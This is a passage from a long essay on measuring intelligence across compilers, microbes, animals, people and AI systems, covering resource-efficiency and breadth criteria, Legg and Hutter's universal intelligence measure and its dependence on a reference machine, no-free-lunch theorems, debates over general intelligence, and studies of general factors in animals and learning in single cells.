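After about 500,000 loops, the compiler has saved as much time as it took to build. This is the right calculation for a business deciding whether to build a compiler, but it is an odd measure of intelligence. An excellent compiler that nobody used would rate as very unintelligent, and it would become more intelligent each time someone ran it, although nothing in it had changed.

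Ignoring the time spent building a system also causes problems. Block's machine, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation, does almost no work when someone talks to it, because the effort went into writing the replies. If we ignore that effort, a machine that can only look things up counts as more efficient than any person who has to think of an answer.

The table also favors the programmer, because it leaves out the time spent learning to program. Suppose that took 10,000 hours and the programmer tunes 1,000 loops in a career. Each loop then takes another 10 hours, making 14 in all, and the compiler matches that after about 143,000 loops. But the people who built the compiler also had to learn to program, and somebody taught them. We could keep adding hours like these until we had included most of the history of mathematics. One of Yudkowsky's readers noted that someone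 with the same genes could build far more today than in the early 1900s, because of what others have discovered since. Another asked whether we could ever say that building a wagon in 1850 took better optimization than building a car in 1950, or only a different amount.

### Bacteria and biochemists

With CRISPR, a bacterium can acquire a defense against a virus from one encounter, without prior training. This is very efficient learning if we count only the resources the cell itself uses. But the cell inherited the machinery, which its lineage took billions of years to evolve.

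If we include those years, they are harder to share out among users than the compiler's building time. The compiler's developers worked on it before most of its users ran it, so we can separate building from use. In evolution, every cell is both a trial and a user, because it tests its own mutations while benefiting from the results of earlier tests. It would also have fed and divided anyway. If we divide the number of past trials by the number of cells, we get one trial per cell, which doesn't measure how clever the design is.

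All known life has a common origin, so a biochemist's lineage is as old as a bacterium's, and counting in years gives neither an advantage. If we count generations, the biochemist looks more efficient, because fast-growing bacteria can go through more than 400,000 generations in the time humans take to go through one. But we also have to add about twenty years of education to the biochemist's total, and perhaps a share of the work of every scientist whose results the biochemist learned.

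Counting all of human evolution among the resources people use has another strange consequence. Yudkowsky wants to say that engineers search more efficiently than natural selection. But natural selection produced the engineers, so if the resources they use include those it used, their first design took more resources than everything natural selection had done to produce them. Under this rule, no product can be more efficient than the process that made it until it has done enough work to spread out the resources used in making it. This resembles the old argument that a machine cannot outdo its designer, and it is just as unhelpful, because the choice of what to count decides the answer.

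Chollet's definition avoids much of this because it depends on what a system has at the start, not on the effort that went into acquiring it. Whether a compiler took two million hours to develop or two, what matters is how much of the solution was already in it, and for most loops nearly all of it was. Similarly, the piece of viral DNA that the bacterium stores is about 30 letters long and contains at most 60 bits of new information, and the cell already had everything it needed to turn those bits into a defense. The biochemist who works out how the defense operates starts with much less of the answer. The human brain took just as long to evolve as the bacterium, but a general ability to learn is not the same as already having the solution to a particular problem.

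This puts the biochemist well ahead of the bacterium, which fits the common feeling that remembering an answer takes less intelligence than working it out. Someone on Tom Murphy's side could fairly object that Chollet assumes what he should prove, since his definition counts a bacterium's built-in solutions against it but not a person's built-in ability to learn. Chollet does this because he wants to measure how systems handle what is new to them, but someone more impressed by a reliable defense than by a flexible mind has no reason to accept his definition.

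### Comparisons that survive any accounting

Comparing the efficiency of two systems gives a clear result when they have the same past and face the same problem. Suppose a mutant amoeba can crawl but cannot detect the chemical signal, and takes a hundred times as long as its normal relatives to reach the food. The difference must come from the missing ability, because practically the same amount of evolution produced both. Two programmers with similar training, or two versions of a compiler that differ in one routine, are almost as easy to compare.

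We can also compare two systems' efficiency when one uses no more of any resource that anyone proposes to count. Someone who finds the prize among 1,024 boxes with ten questions is more efficient than someone of the same education who opens 512 boxes, whether we count trials, minutes or effort. This is Yudkowsky's partial order, which requires no exchange rate between resources.

The comparisons that started the argument mostly fail both conditions. The compiler takes less time per loop than the programmer but more time in advance, so the result depends on the number of loops. The bacterium defends itself without a laboratory or twenty years of education, but a biochemist can aim Cas9 at a virus that no bacterium has encountered. GPT-6.2 Astra needs fewer actions than most people to learn an unfamiliar game, but it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The efficiency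 criterion includes no rule for deciding whether that training counts among the resources used to learn the game.

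## Breadth as the criterion

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds both. A person can watch them and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Yudkowsky uses this example to explain why his definition of intelligence requires working across domains as well as efficiency. The *breadth criterion* keeps only the first requirement and defines intelligence as how well a system does across many different domains. Someone who adopts it doesn't have to decide whether an AI system's training counts as a resource, but does have to decide which domains count and how much weight to give each.

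Compilers and microbes do badly by this criterion, however well they do their own tasks. Clang can replace a loop with a formula, but it can't learn to play checkers. *E. coli* is less narrow, since it can live on many sugars, swim toward food and repair its own DNA. But a cell inherits separate machinery for each of these jobs and can't use any of it for a job unlike those its ancestors faced.

A small change in the problem often defeats a specialist. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that beavers piled sticks against a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, although there was no leak to stop.

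The example slightly oversimplifies the bee. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target in return for sugar water, something bumblebees don't do in the wild. It is also unclear how many domains a bee has. Building a hive could count as one domain or as several, such as making wax, shaping cells and storing honey. If we counted each sugar that *E. coli* can digest as a domain, *E. coli* would have more domains than Deep Blue. A comparison of breadth therefore needs a list of domains and a way of weighting them.

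### Adding up every environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their proposed list of environments includes everything a computer could simulate. They want the definition to cover flies and robots as well as people. The agent is whatever is acting, and the environment is whatever it acts on. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because a fly can't understand a task explained in words.

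In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The formal definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

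- π is the agent, described by how it chooses each action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
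- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should expect simple explanations to be true. Intelligence tests already assume this. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

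The measure puts simple cases in a plausible order. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in other environments. A basic learning program scores higher than Deep Blue if it keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. A version that also stores the previous step scores higher still, because it can succeed in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions.

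Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. They suggest that some learning programs might do better, since much of the human brain is specialized for handling signals from human sense organs. So a person who outscores a bee and a beaver might still not rank first.

No program can calculate K exactly, so any real test has to approximate the measure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype that generated random programs in a tiny programming language, treated each as an environment and recorded how much reward several learning programs collected. The more sophisticated learners generally scored higher, as they should on a sound test. But the learners were all computer programs, and nobody has worked out how to give such a test to a bacterium.

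### How one bit can reverse the verdict

K depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. An invented example with two environments shows why this matters. The agent has to optimize loops in the first environment and learn an unfamiliar board game in the second. A compiler scores 0.9 in the first and 0.05 in the second, and a person scores 0.5 and 0.6.

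Suppose the reference machine has built-in commands for handling program code. The loop environment then takes 1 bit to describe and the game takes 2, which gives weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Another machine has built-in commands for boards and pieces, so the weights are the other way around. (Real descriptions would be much longer.)

| Agent | Loops | Board game | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
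|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.4625 | 0.25 |
| Person | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.425 |

The compiler leads on the first machine and the person leads on the second, although neither of them has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Changing machines, like changing programming languages, adds at most the length of a translator to K. This usually makes K a good measure of complexity, since 100 extra bits hardly matter if a description is a billion bits long. But the weights are powers of 2, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. In the example, changing each description by one bit is enough to reverse the ranking.

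They hoped that the choice of reference machine would make little difference among highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice can make almost any difference unless the machine is restricted in some way. Their main subject is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

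Leike and Hutter then gave AIXI a different machine, on which a very short program describes a trap. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but if the agent ever deviates, its reward is zero forever. AIXI considers the trap so likely that it departs from the policy only if it expects almost nothing from continuing, so it never finds out that there is no trap. If the policy is a bad one, the most intelligent agent possible scores near the bottom of the original scale.

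Conversely, for any agent that a computer could run, there is a reference machine that gives it a score close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

We might try to avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Yudkowsky fell back on this partial order, with resources in place of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments it never ranks one agent above another, so it doesn't rank even a biochemist above an agent that does nothing. Whenever one agent does better than another in some environment, they must have acted differently at some point, and there is another environment that rewards the second agent's choice from then on and punishes the first's.

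One reply is that we should use a natural machine instead of the rigged ones in these proofs. Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another suggestion is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and some rigged machines would still qualify. For example, if AIXI is to keep to the policy until its expected reward falls below one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it can also be short, because a policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

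A better reply, I think many defenders of the measure would say, is that some verdicts hold for any machine that nobody has rigged.

In the example, the compiler leads only if loops make up more than about 58% of the total weight. Only a very peculiar machine would give loops that much weight among everything a computer could simulate. The same reasoning favors a person over a bacterium, but it helps much less in comparing two systems that both do fairly well in many environments.

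*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, to justify giving simpler environments more weight. Other weights would need a justification too. If we weighted environments by how common they are on Earth, organisms that live in soil and seawater would score very highly. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on the planet.

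### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to cast doubt on the idea of general intelligence. David Wolpert published one about learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, one about search in 1997.

Suppose a dealer lays out three cards, each red or black, turns over the first two and asks players to predict the third. There are eight possible rows. A player who always predicts that the third card will match the first is right for four of them, and a player who always predicts that it won't is right for the other four. Every other rule is also right for four, because any first two cards leave two possible rows, one ending in red and one in black.

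The theorem about learning shows that no method predicts unseen cases better than any other when we average over every possible pattern and give each the same weight. The theorem about search is similar. If every way of assigning scores to the candidates is equally likely, all methods that never check the same candidate twice find high scores equally fast on average, so moving toward better candidates works no better than moving toward worse ones.

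By this standard, a biochemist's predictions are only as good as coin tosses. The proofs are correct, but almost all the worlds in the average have no regularities. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rows of 100 cards, and fewer than one in 500,000 of them can be described in at least 20 bits fewer than it takes to list the cards. If the dealer uses only rows that repeat one color or alternate between two, the first player is always right and the second is always wrong.

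Our world has many regularities of this kind, so a method that looks for them can do well in many domains. Legg and Hutter answer the theorems this way, noting that their measure does not weight all environments equally. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that people can operate in any orderly world whose processes are not too complicated, not just on the savanna. Still, the theorems show that a system must assume something about the world to be general.

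In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues use the theorems to argue against definitions of general intelligence that cover everything computable. They add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. But not every task needs its own share. Someone who has learned arithmetic by counting sheep doesn't have to learn it again to count money, so the energy argument isn't decisive. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but note that it can also hurt, because the tasks may compete for the same capacity.

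Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it. This is a good reason to use specialists for important jobs, but it does not show that specialists are more intelligent by the breadth criterion, because a generalist can lose to a different specialist at every task and still do better overall than any of them.

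### Is generality all or nothing?

Legg and Hutter treat breadth as a matter of degree, but David Deutsch, who proposed the test for evolved robots, thinks a system is either general or not. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he compares ways of writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols, or longer rows of the old ones, as numbers get larger. Ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number, so no later system could express more of them.

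Deutsch thinks something similar happened to minds. He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning they can understand anything that any being could. Some people think faster or remember more than others, but computers and paper can make up for these differences. On this view, no alien or machine could be more general than a person, and a bacterium isn't general at all because it explains nothing.

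Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* by comparing general intelligence with Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. A simple pocket calculator is not Turing-complete, and adding keys for more kinds of sums would not change that. Ruthenis argues that people can form a model of any mathematical object and that mathematics can describe everything in the world, so people can solve problems in any environment. Some things are too complicated to hold in one's head, but Ruthenis regards this as a limit on how much people can think about at once, which pen and paper can ease. People also group details together, treating a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market.

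Ruthenis thinks some general minds are more capable than others, since they can differ in working memory, in how often they use their general reasoning and in how easily instinct overrides it. Ruthenis even says that people are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating.

In a discussion of the essay, Ruthenis gives the example of someone who has completely forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing an opponent who moves at random. This person would probably work out that the center square is valuable without playing any games, even in their head. Ruthenis thinks animals can't do this, because they learn what a new thing is good for only by dealing with it, as when they taste an unfamiliar fruit.

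One reader replied that the threshold of Turing-completeness is too low to explain much. Ordinary computers crossed it decades ago, and being able to run every program doesn't help find the right one. Ruthenis answered that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that general intelligence is the further ability to make plans with a new concept as soon as one has it. The reader doubted that animals lack this ability. Nobody can explain the rules of tic-tac-toe to a chimpanzee, but that may be because chimpanzees lack language rather than the ability to plan with new concepts. On this account, people became more capable than other animals gradually, as language let each generation add to what earlier ones had learned.

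The early history of our species fits both accounts. People lived by hunting and gathering for many thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Ruthenis thinks they had already crossed the threshold and needed time to make use of it, while the reader thinks the slow accumulation of knowledge was itself the change.

Even if there is a threshold, differences of degree matter for comparing systems. Among systems that have crossed it, one may solve a problem in an afternoon and another may need a million years. It would also be hard to tell from a system's behavior whether it had crossed the threshold. Ruthenis admitted this about language models, but argued that those available at the time had no general intelligence, only an enormous stock of ready-made methods that they could adjust in known ways. That claim is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved theorems that nobody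 had proved before, although someone could still argue that they did so by combining methods from their training.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether even people have general intelligence. One of them, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, had complained about the term before. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* reports a talk in which he said that "human intelligence is not generalized at all" and that the problems we can imagine are not all the problems there are.

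The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun on a podcast that December: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it because people don't have enough memory to search all the possible lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with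 science and the 747.

Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues answered Hassabis directly in a paper two months later. They deny confusing the two terms and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt it is obvious that the brain is roughly Turing-complete, but argue that even if it is, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think we fail to notice this because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

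The fraction of possible rules that a brain could learn is certainly tiny. Consider pictures made of 100 dots, each black or white. There are about 10³⁰ such pictures, and a rule for sorting them into two piles assigns each picture to one pile, so there are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ possible rules. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits could be in at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so it could learn almost none of these rules. But nearly all of the rules are patternless lists that no system of reasonable size could learn and nobody has any use for. This way of counting would make everything in the universe extremely narrow, so it does not help us compare a person with a compiler.

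The paper's examples from ordinary life are more relevant. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better. That is true, but breadth doesn't require being the best at anything. The paper also mentions echolocation, which some animals use but people can't do at a high level. Some blind people have learned to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They are much worse at it than bats, but that they can learn it at all is evidence for Hassabis's side.

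Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to outdo people at anything they do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. This ability is very broad by most people's standards, and they avoid calling it general mainly because it does not cover every possible task. Hassabis uses "general" for a system that could learn any computable task given unlimited resources. Both sides accept that real brains are finite and that people can learn a remarkable variety of things, so much of the disagreement is about the word "general".

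### Are current AI systems general?

By 2026 some researchers thought that AI was already broad enough to count as generally intelligent. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says the comment came out of a year of discussion among its four authors, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. According to the summary in *Turing cycles* (2026), they argue that AI can do many of the clever things people do, that the best systems are not confined to one kind of task, and that Turing would have accepted them as intelligent. Turing's test was partly a test of breadth, since the questioner can raise almost any subject.

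*Turing cycles* disputes the question more than this argument, saying that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase has acquired other meanings, including the ability to do most economically valuable work. A system could have broad abilities and still not meet that standard.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that the case for general intelligence in AI relies too heavily on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions. A high score shows that a system can do the tasks on the test, but we need a further reason to expect that it can do others. For people, that reason is that mental abilities tend to correlate, and whether they do in machines is a separate question. The objection is fair for any one benchmark, but it weakens as the same system succeeds at more kinds of work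 that nobody designed as a test.

LeCun was still unconvinced in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he said that a system shows real intelligence by solving new problems without any prior training, not through accumulated knowledge or skills. Taken literally, this standard would exclude people too, since nobody solves a problem in biochemistry without years of learning. If it only means no training on that particular problem, current AI systems have met it many times. In the same article, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini program, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models generally intelligent, but he thought they still could not learn from experience.

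### Is natural selection a generalist?

The bee and the beaver fail the breadth test, but natural selection, which produced them both, also produced eyes, spider silk and CRISPR. It can work on any problem, whether in optics, chemistry or construction, as long as the solution affects how many offspring an organism leaves. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution works across domains, though not quite as well as people do, and he rates it poorly because it needs so many trials. Someone who judges by breadth and ignores efficiency should therefore rate natural selection very highly.

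Evolution's range has limits. In the wild it selects only for reproductive success, so no lineage has evolved a proof of a theorem. People can give it other goals by controlling which organisms reproduce, as Arnold's group did with its enzymes, but then they supply some of the breadth. Evolution also does poorly on problems where partial solutions don't help, such as Valiant's rule about an odd number of conditions.

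A more serious difficulty is that natural selection carries little from one domain to another. The person in Yudkowsky's example used an idea from the bee to improve the beaver's dam, but beavers can't inherit anything from bees. Bacteria do pass genes between species, and a lineage can evolve new uses for old parts, as with feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. But for the most part, natural selection is a large number of separate searches that use the same method, and adaptations that evolve in one lineage pass only to its descendants.

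Natural selection does better than any one person if breadth is measured by the number of domains in which a process has produced good solutions. But if breadth means using the same knowledge and abilities in many domains, natural selection does much worse, and so does a collection of specialized tools.

Legg and Hutter's measure would probably also give natural selection a low score. We could treat a lineage as the agent, its variants as actions and its offspring as the reward. But the rewards in each environment can't add up to more than 1, and in many environments most of the reward comes early. In several of their examples the available reward halves at every step, so an agent that needs 20 steps to learn what to do misses all but about a millionth of it. Legg and Hutter left computing power out of their definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent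 than a human just because its brain was smaller. But they acknowledged that their measure rewards learning quickly from experience. To judge natural selection by breadth alone, we would need a test without a time limit, but that test would also favor agents that simply try every possibility.

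## Testing microbes, animals, people and machines on common scales

Psychologists compare people by their scores on the same tests, whereas Legg and Hutter started from every environment a computer could simulate. Giving the same tests to animals, microbes and machines might avoid some of the arguments about weights and resources, but only under conditions that are much easier to meet with people.

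To compare subjects on a common scale, a tester needs tasks that all of them can attempt. A vocabulary test excludes chimpanzees, and a string-pulling test excludes bacteria. The scores also have to mean the same thing for each subject. A rat that ignores a lever may not have learned what the lever does, or it may not be hungry. Summing up the results in one number further requires that subjects who do well on some tasks tend to do well on the others. Otherwise the number depends on which tasks the tester chose.

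### The general factor in people and animals

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern with almost every kind of mental test. They summarize it with a statistic called *g*, for "general factor", which is the weighted total of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation among people as possible. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) write in *The evolution of general intelligence* that *g* accounts for around 40% of this variation, and that the rest comes from narrower abilities and the peculiarities of each test. They add that *g* predicts school results, job performance and even health better than specific abilities do.

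Their review also covers several dozen studies of animals. Mice have provided the most evidence, often from a standard set of five tasks, including navigating a maze, telling odors apart and learning to avoid a shock. Mice that are quick at one of these tend to be quick at the others, and the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation. In one study, high-scoring mice were also better at working out by elimination what a new item meant.

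These percentages look very similar to the human one, but they need some care. Even if five tasks have nothing to do with one another, each accounts for a fifth of the total variation, so the first factor can't fall below 20%. If *k* tasks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor's share is:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise exactly in step. If the correlations differ from task to task, their average can be lower than this formula suggests but not higher. We can therefore work backwards from a published percentage to the highest average correlation it allows:

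| Subjects | Number tested | Tasks | First factor's share | Highest average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on a set of ten tests (for illustration) | many thousands | 10 | 40% | 0.33 |
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |
| Bowerbirds | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 0.13 |

So the mice come close to people in percentage, but their abilities are less strongly correlated. Small samples can also inflate the percentage. Another study of bowerbirds found a first factor of 44%, but it tested only 11 birds, and six unrelated tasks would give close to 40% by chance in a sample that small. The macaques have the highest figure in the table, but they ranged from young adults to very old animals, and the old ones did worse. Aging would make their scores correlate even if the abilities were otherwise independent.

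In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Poirier and colleagues used correlations between pairs of tasks rather than first factors. The average across 555 correlations was 0.185, which they considered rather weak support for general intelligence in animals. Franck Ramus, commenting on Burkart and colleagues' review, objected that *g* might simply emerge from many abilities that are each useful on their own, in which case evolution need never have selected for general intelligence itself. The review also mentions a model in which abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help one another develop.

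### From individuals to species

Even a strong *g* among mice would not show how mice compare with people, because it ranks each mouse only against other mice. A mouse and a person who are each well above average for their species hold similar positions in two unconnected rankings.

Comparisons between species use differences between their averages, which need not follow the pattern within a species. For example, monkeys with good memories might be no better at using tools than others of their species, but one species could still be better than another at both. The two abilities would then be correlated across species but not within them. Burkart and colleagues therefore write *g* for a factor found among individuals and *G* for one found among species.

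The best-known search for *G* is by Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* They collected experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) of non-human primates. The experiments used 30 procedures covering nine kinds of problem, such as getting food off a bent wire, picking the odd one out of three objects and remembering where a reward was hidden. Their statistical model gave each genus one overall score, plus adjustments for any kind of problem at which it was especially good or bad.

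The adjustments made no difference. The overall scores alone put 194 of 229 pairs of genera (about 85%) in the right order, and the great apes did significantly better than every other group. The result held when the researchers counted each animal only once, with 89% of 166 pairs in the right order.

That is impressive agreement for experiments that different laboratories carried out over several decades, but some of it was inevitable because the model had used these same comparisons to estimate the scores. The researchers had also left out procedures on which no genera differed. Some samples were tiny, and one memory experiment included only one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls the data "neither accurate nor comprehensive". Deaner and colleagues themselves rejected ranking all species on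 one scale of intelligence, and allowed that apes might have several separate abilities that evolved together.

In a 2011 study, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species using reports of everyday behavior instead of experiments. They counted published reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food, and corrected for how much researchers had studied each species. One factor accounted for about 65% of the variation, so the average correlation between the five measures could be at most 0.56. Species with high scores also tended to have larger brains and do better in laboratory learning experiments. In *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014) write that a great majority of primate studies, including this one, found a general factor.

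Reports from the wild may underestimate a species that doesn't use tools simply because it has no need for them. In earlier data that Reader and Laland collected, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys accounted for 96% of reported tool use, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*. Experiments don't have this problem, and a large one on short-term memory in 41 primate species gives *G* some support. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* reports that species with larger brains did better, whereas none of 11 measures of the demands of their way of life had predicted the scores.

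Other experiments fit *G* less well. Amici and colleagues (2010) gave three tasks to three species of monkey and the four great apes and found no clear division between monkeys and apes, because the order of the species changed from task to task. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks about objects, quantities and other individuals, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, but the children did far better on social ones. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs, which have much smaller brains than apes, had average scores on the battery that were not substantially different from those of monkeys and apes in many respects, though the sample was small. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes eight young ravens that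 matched adult apes on an adapted version of the battery.

The similar scores could mean that the species are similar, or that the battery can't tell them apart. A reanalysis of Herrmann's data found no general factor (*g*) even among the children, although human tests almost always show one. A later study of 99 chimpanzees found a *g* using 13 of the battery's tasks. Since tasks from the same battery produced a *g* in one analysis but not the other, I think we should be cautious about drawing conclusions from either result.

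### Macphail's objection

All these comparisons assume that an animal with a low score lacks the ability being tested. The British psychologist Euan Macphail questioned this in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982). He argued that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, whether fish, pigeons or monkeys. An animal might fail because the reward didn't interest it, because it couldn't see the objects well or because the task required an awkward movement. Macphail thought we should assume that species are equally intelligent until researchers have ruled out such explanations. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to language.

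He had good examples. In a reversal task, an animal learns that food is under one of two objects, and then the experimenter moves the food to the other. Rats get better at this with each reversal. Early experiments suggested that fish do not, but they did when later experimenters changed the conditions. In another task, an animal is given a series of new pairs of objects and has to learn which object in each pair is the right one. Rats seemed poor at getting faster at this, but they did very well when Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz used smells instead of sights in 1974.

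Deaner and colleagues replied that one unsuitable test may put a species at a disadvantage, but many different tests are unlikely to all do so. In several of their procedures, nearly every animal mastered the basic task of uncovering a dish of food. Differences appeared only when the experimenters changed something else, such as how long the animal had to remember which dish to choose. Poor eyesight can't easily explain why macaques did worse than apes, since the two see about equally well.

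One of the procedures in their analysis deals with Macphail's objection more directly. Duane Rumbaugh trained each animal until it chose the right object 67% of the time on some problems and 84% on others, then switched the reward to the other object. Every species therefore started the reversal at the same levels of accuracy, however long it took to reach them. More training should make switching harder for an animal that has merely formed a habit and easier for one that has grasped the rule. Chimpanzees and gorillas did best, followed by orangutans and macaques, and lemurs were near the bottom. The talapoin, a small African monkey, came last, below the mouse lemurs.

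The replies work fairly well for primates, which mostly rely on their eyes and hands, but less well for more distant species. Deaner and colleagues admitted that all their tests were visual and that nobody had checked whether lemurs would do better with smells. They also had to leave squirrel monkeys out of one procedure because most of them never tried to solve the problem. A fish and a monkey may differ in motivation and perception in so many ways that we may never rule them all out. This makes Macphail's view hard to refute, but it also makes the lack of a proven difference poor evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

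### Can a single cell learn?

Researchers have tested microbes for two forms of learning using chemicals, vibrations and electric fields, because microbes can react to these but can't do tasks such as pulling a string.

The simpler form is habituation, in which an organism gradually stops responding to something harmless. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes this in *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that learns to ignore a harmless mechanical stimulus. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a giant cell with many nuclei, also habituates. Researchers made it cross a bridge containing quinine, a bitter substance it normally avoids, to reach food. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that its aversion faded over five days. Slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not simply become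 tired or less sensitive to everything. When a habituated slime mould fused with another, the learned response survived.

The second form is associative learning, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021), most scientists came to believe that single cells can habituate but can't learn associations, and dismissed contrary reports as impossible to reproduce or open to simpler explanations.

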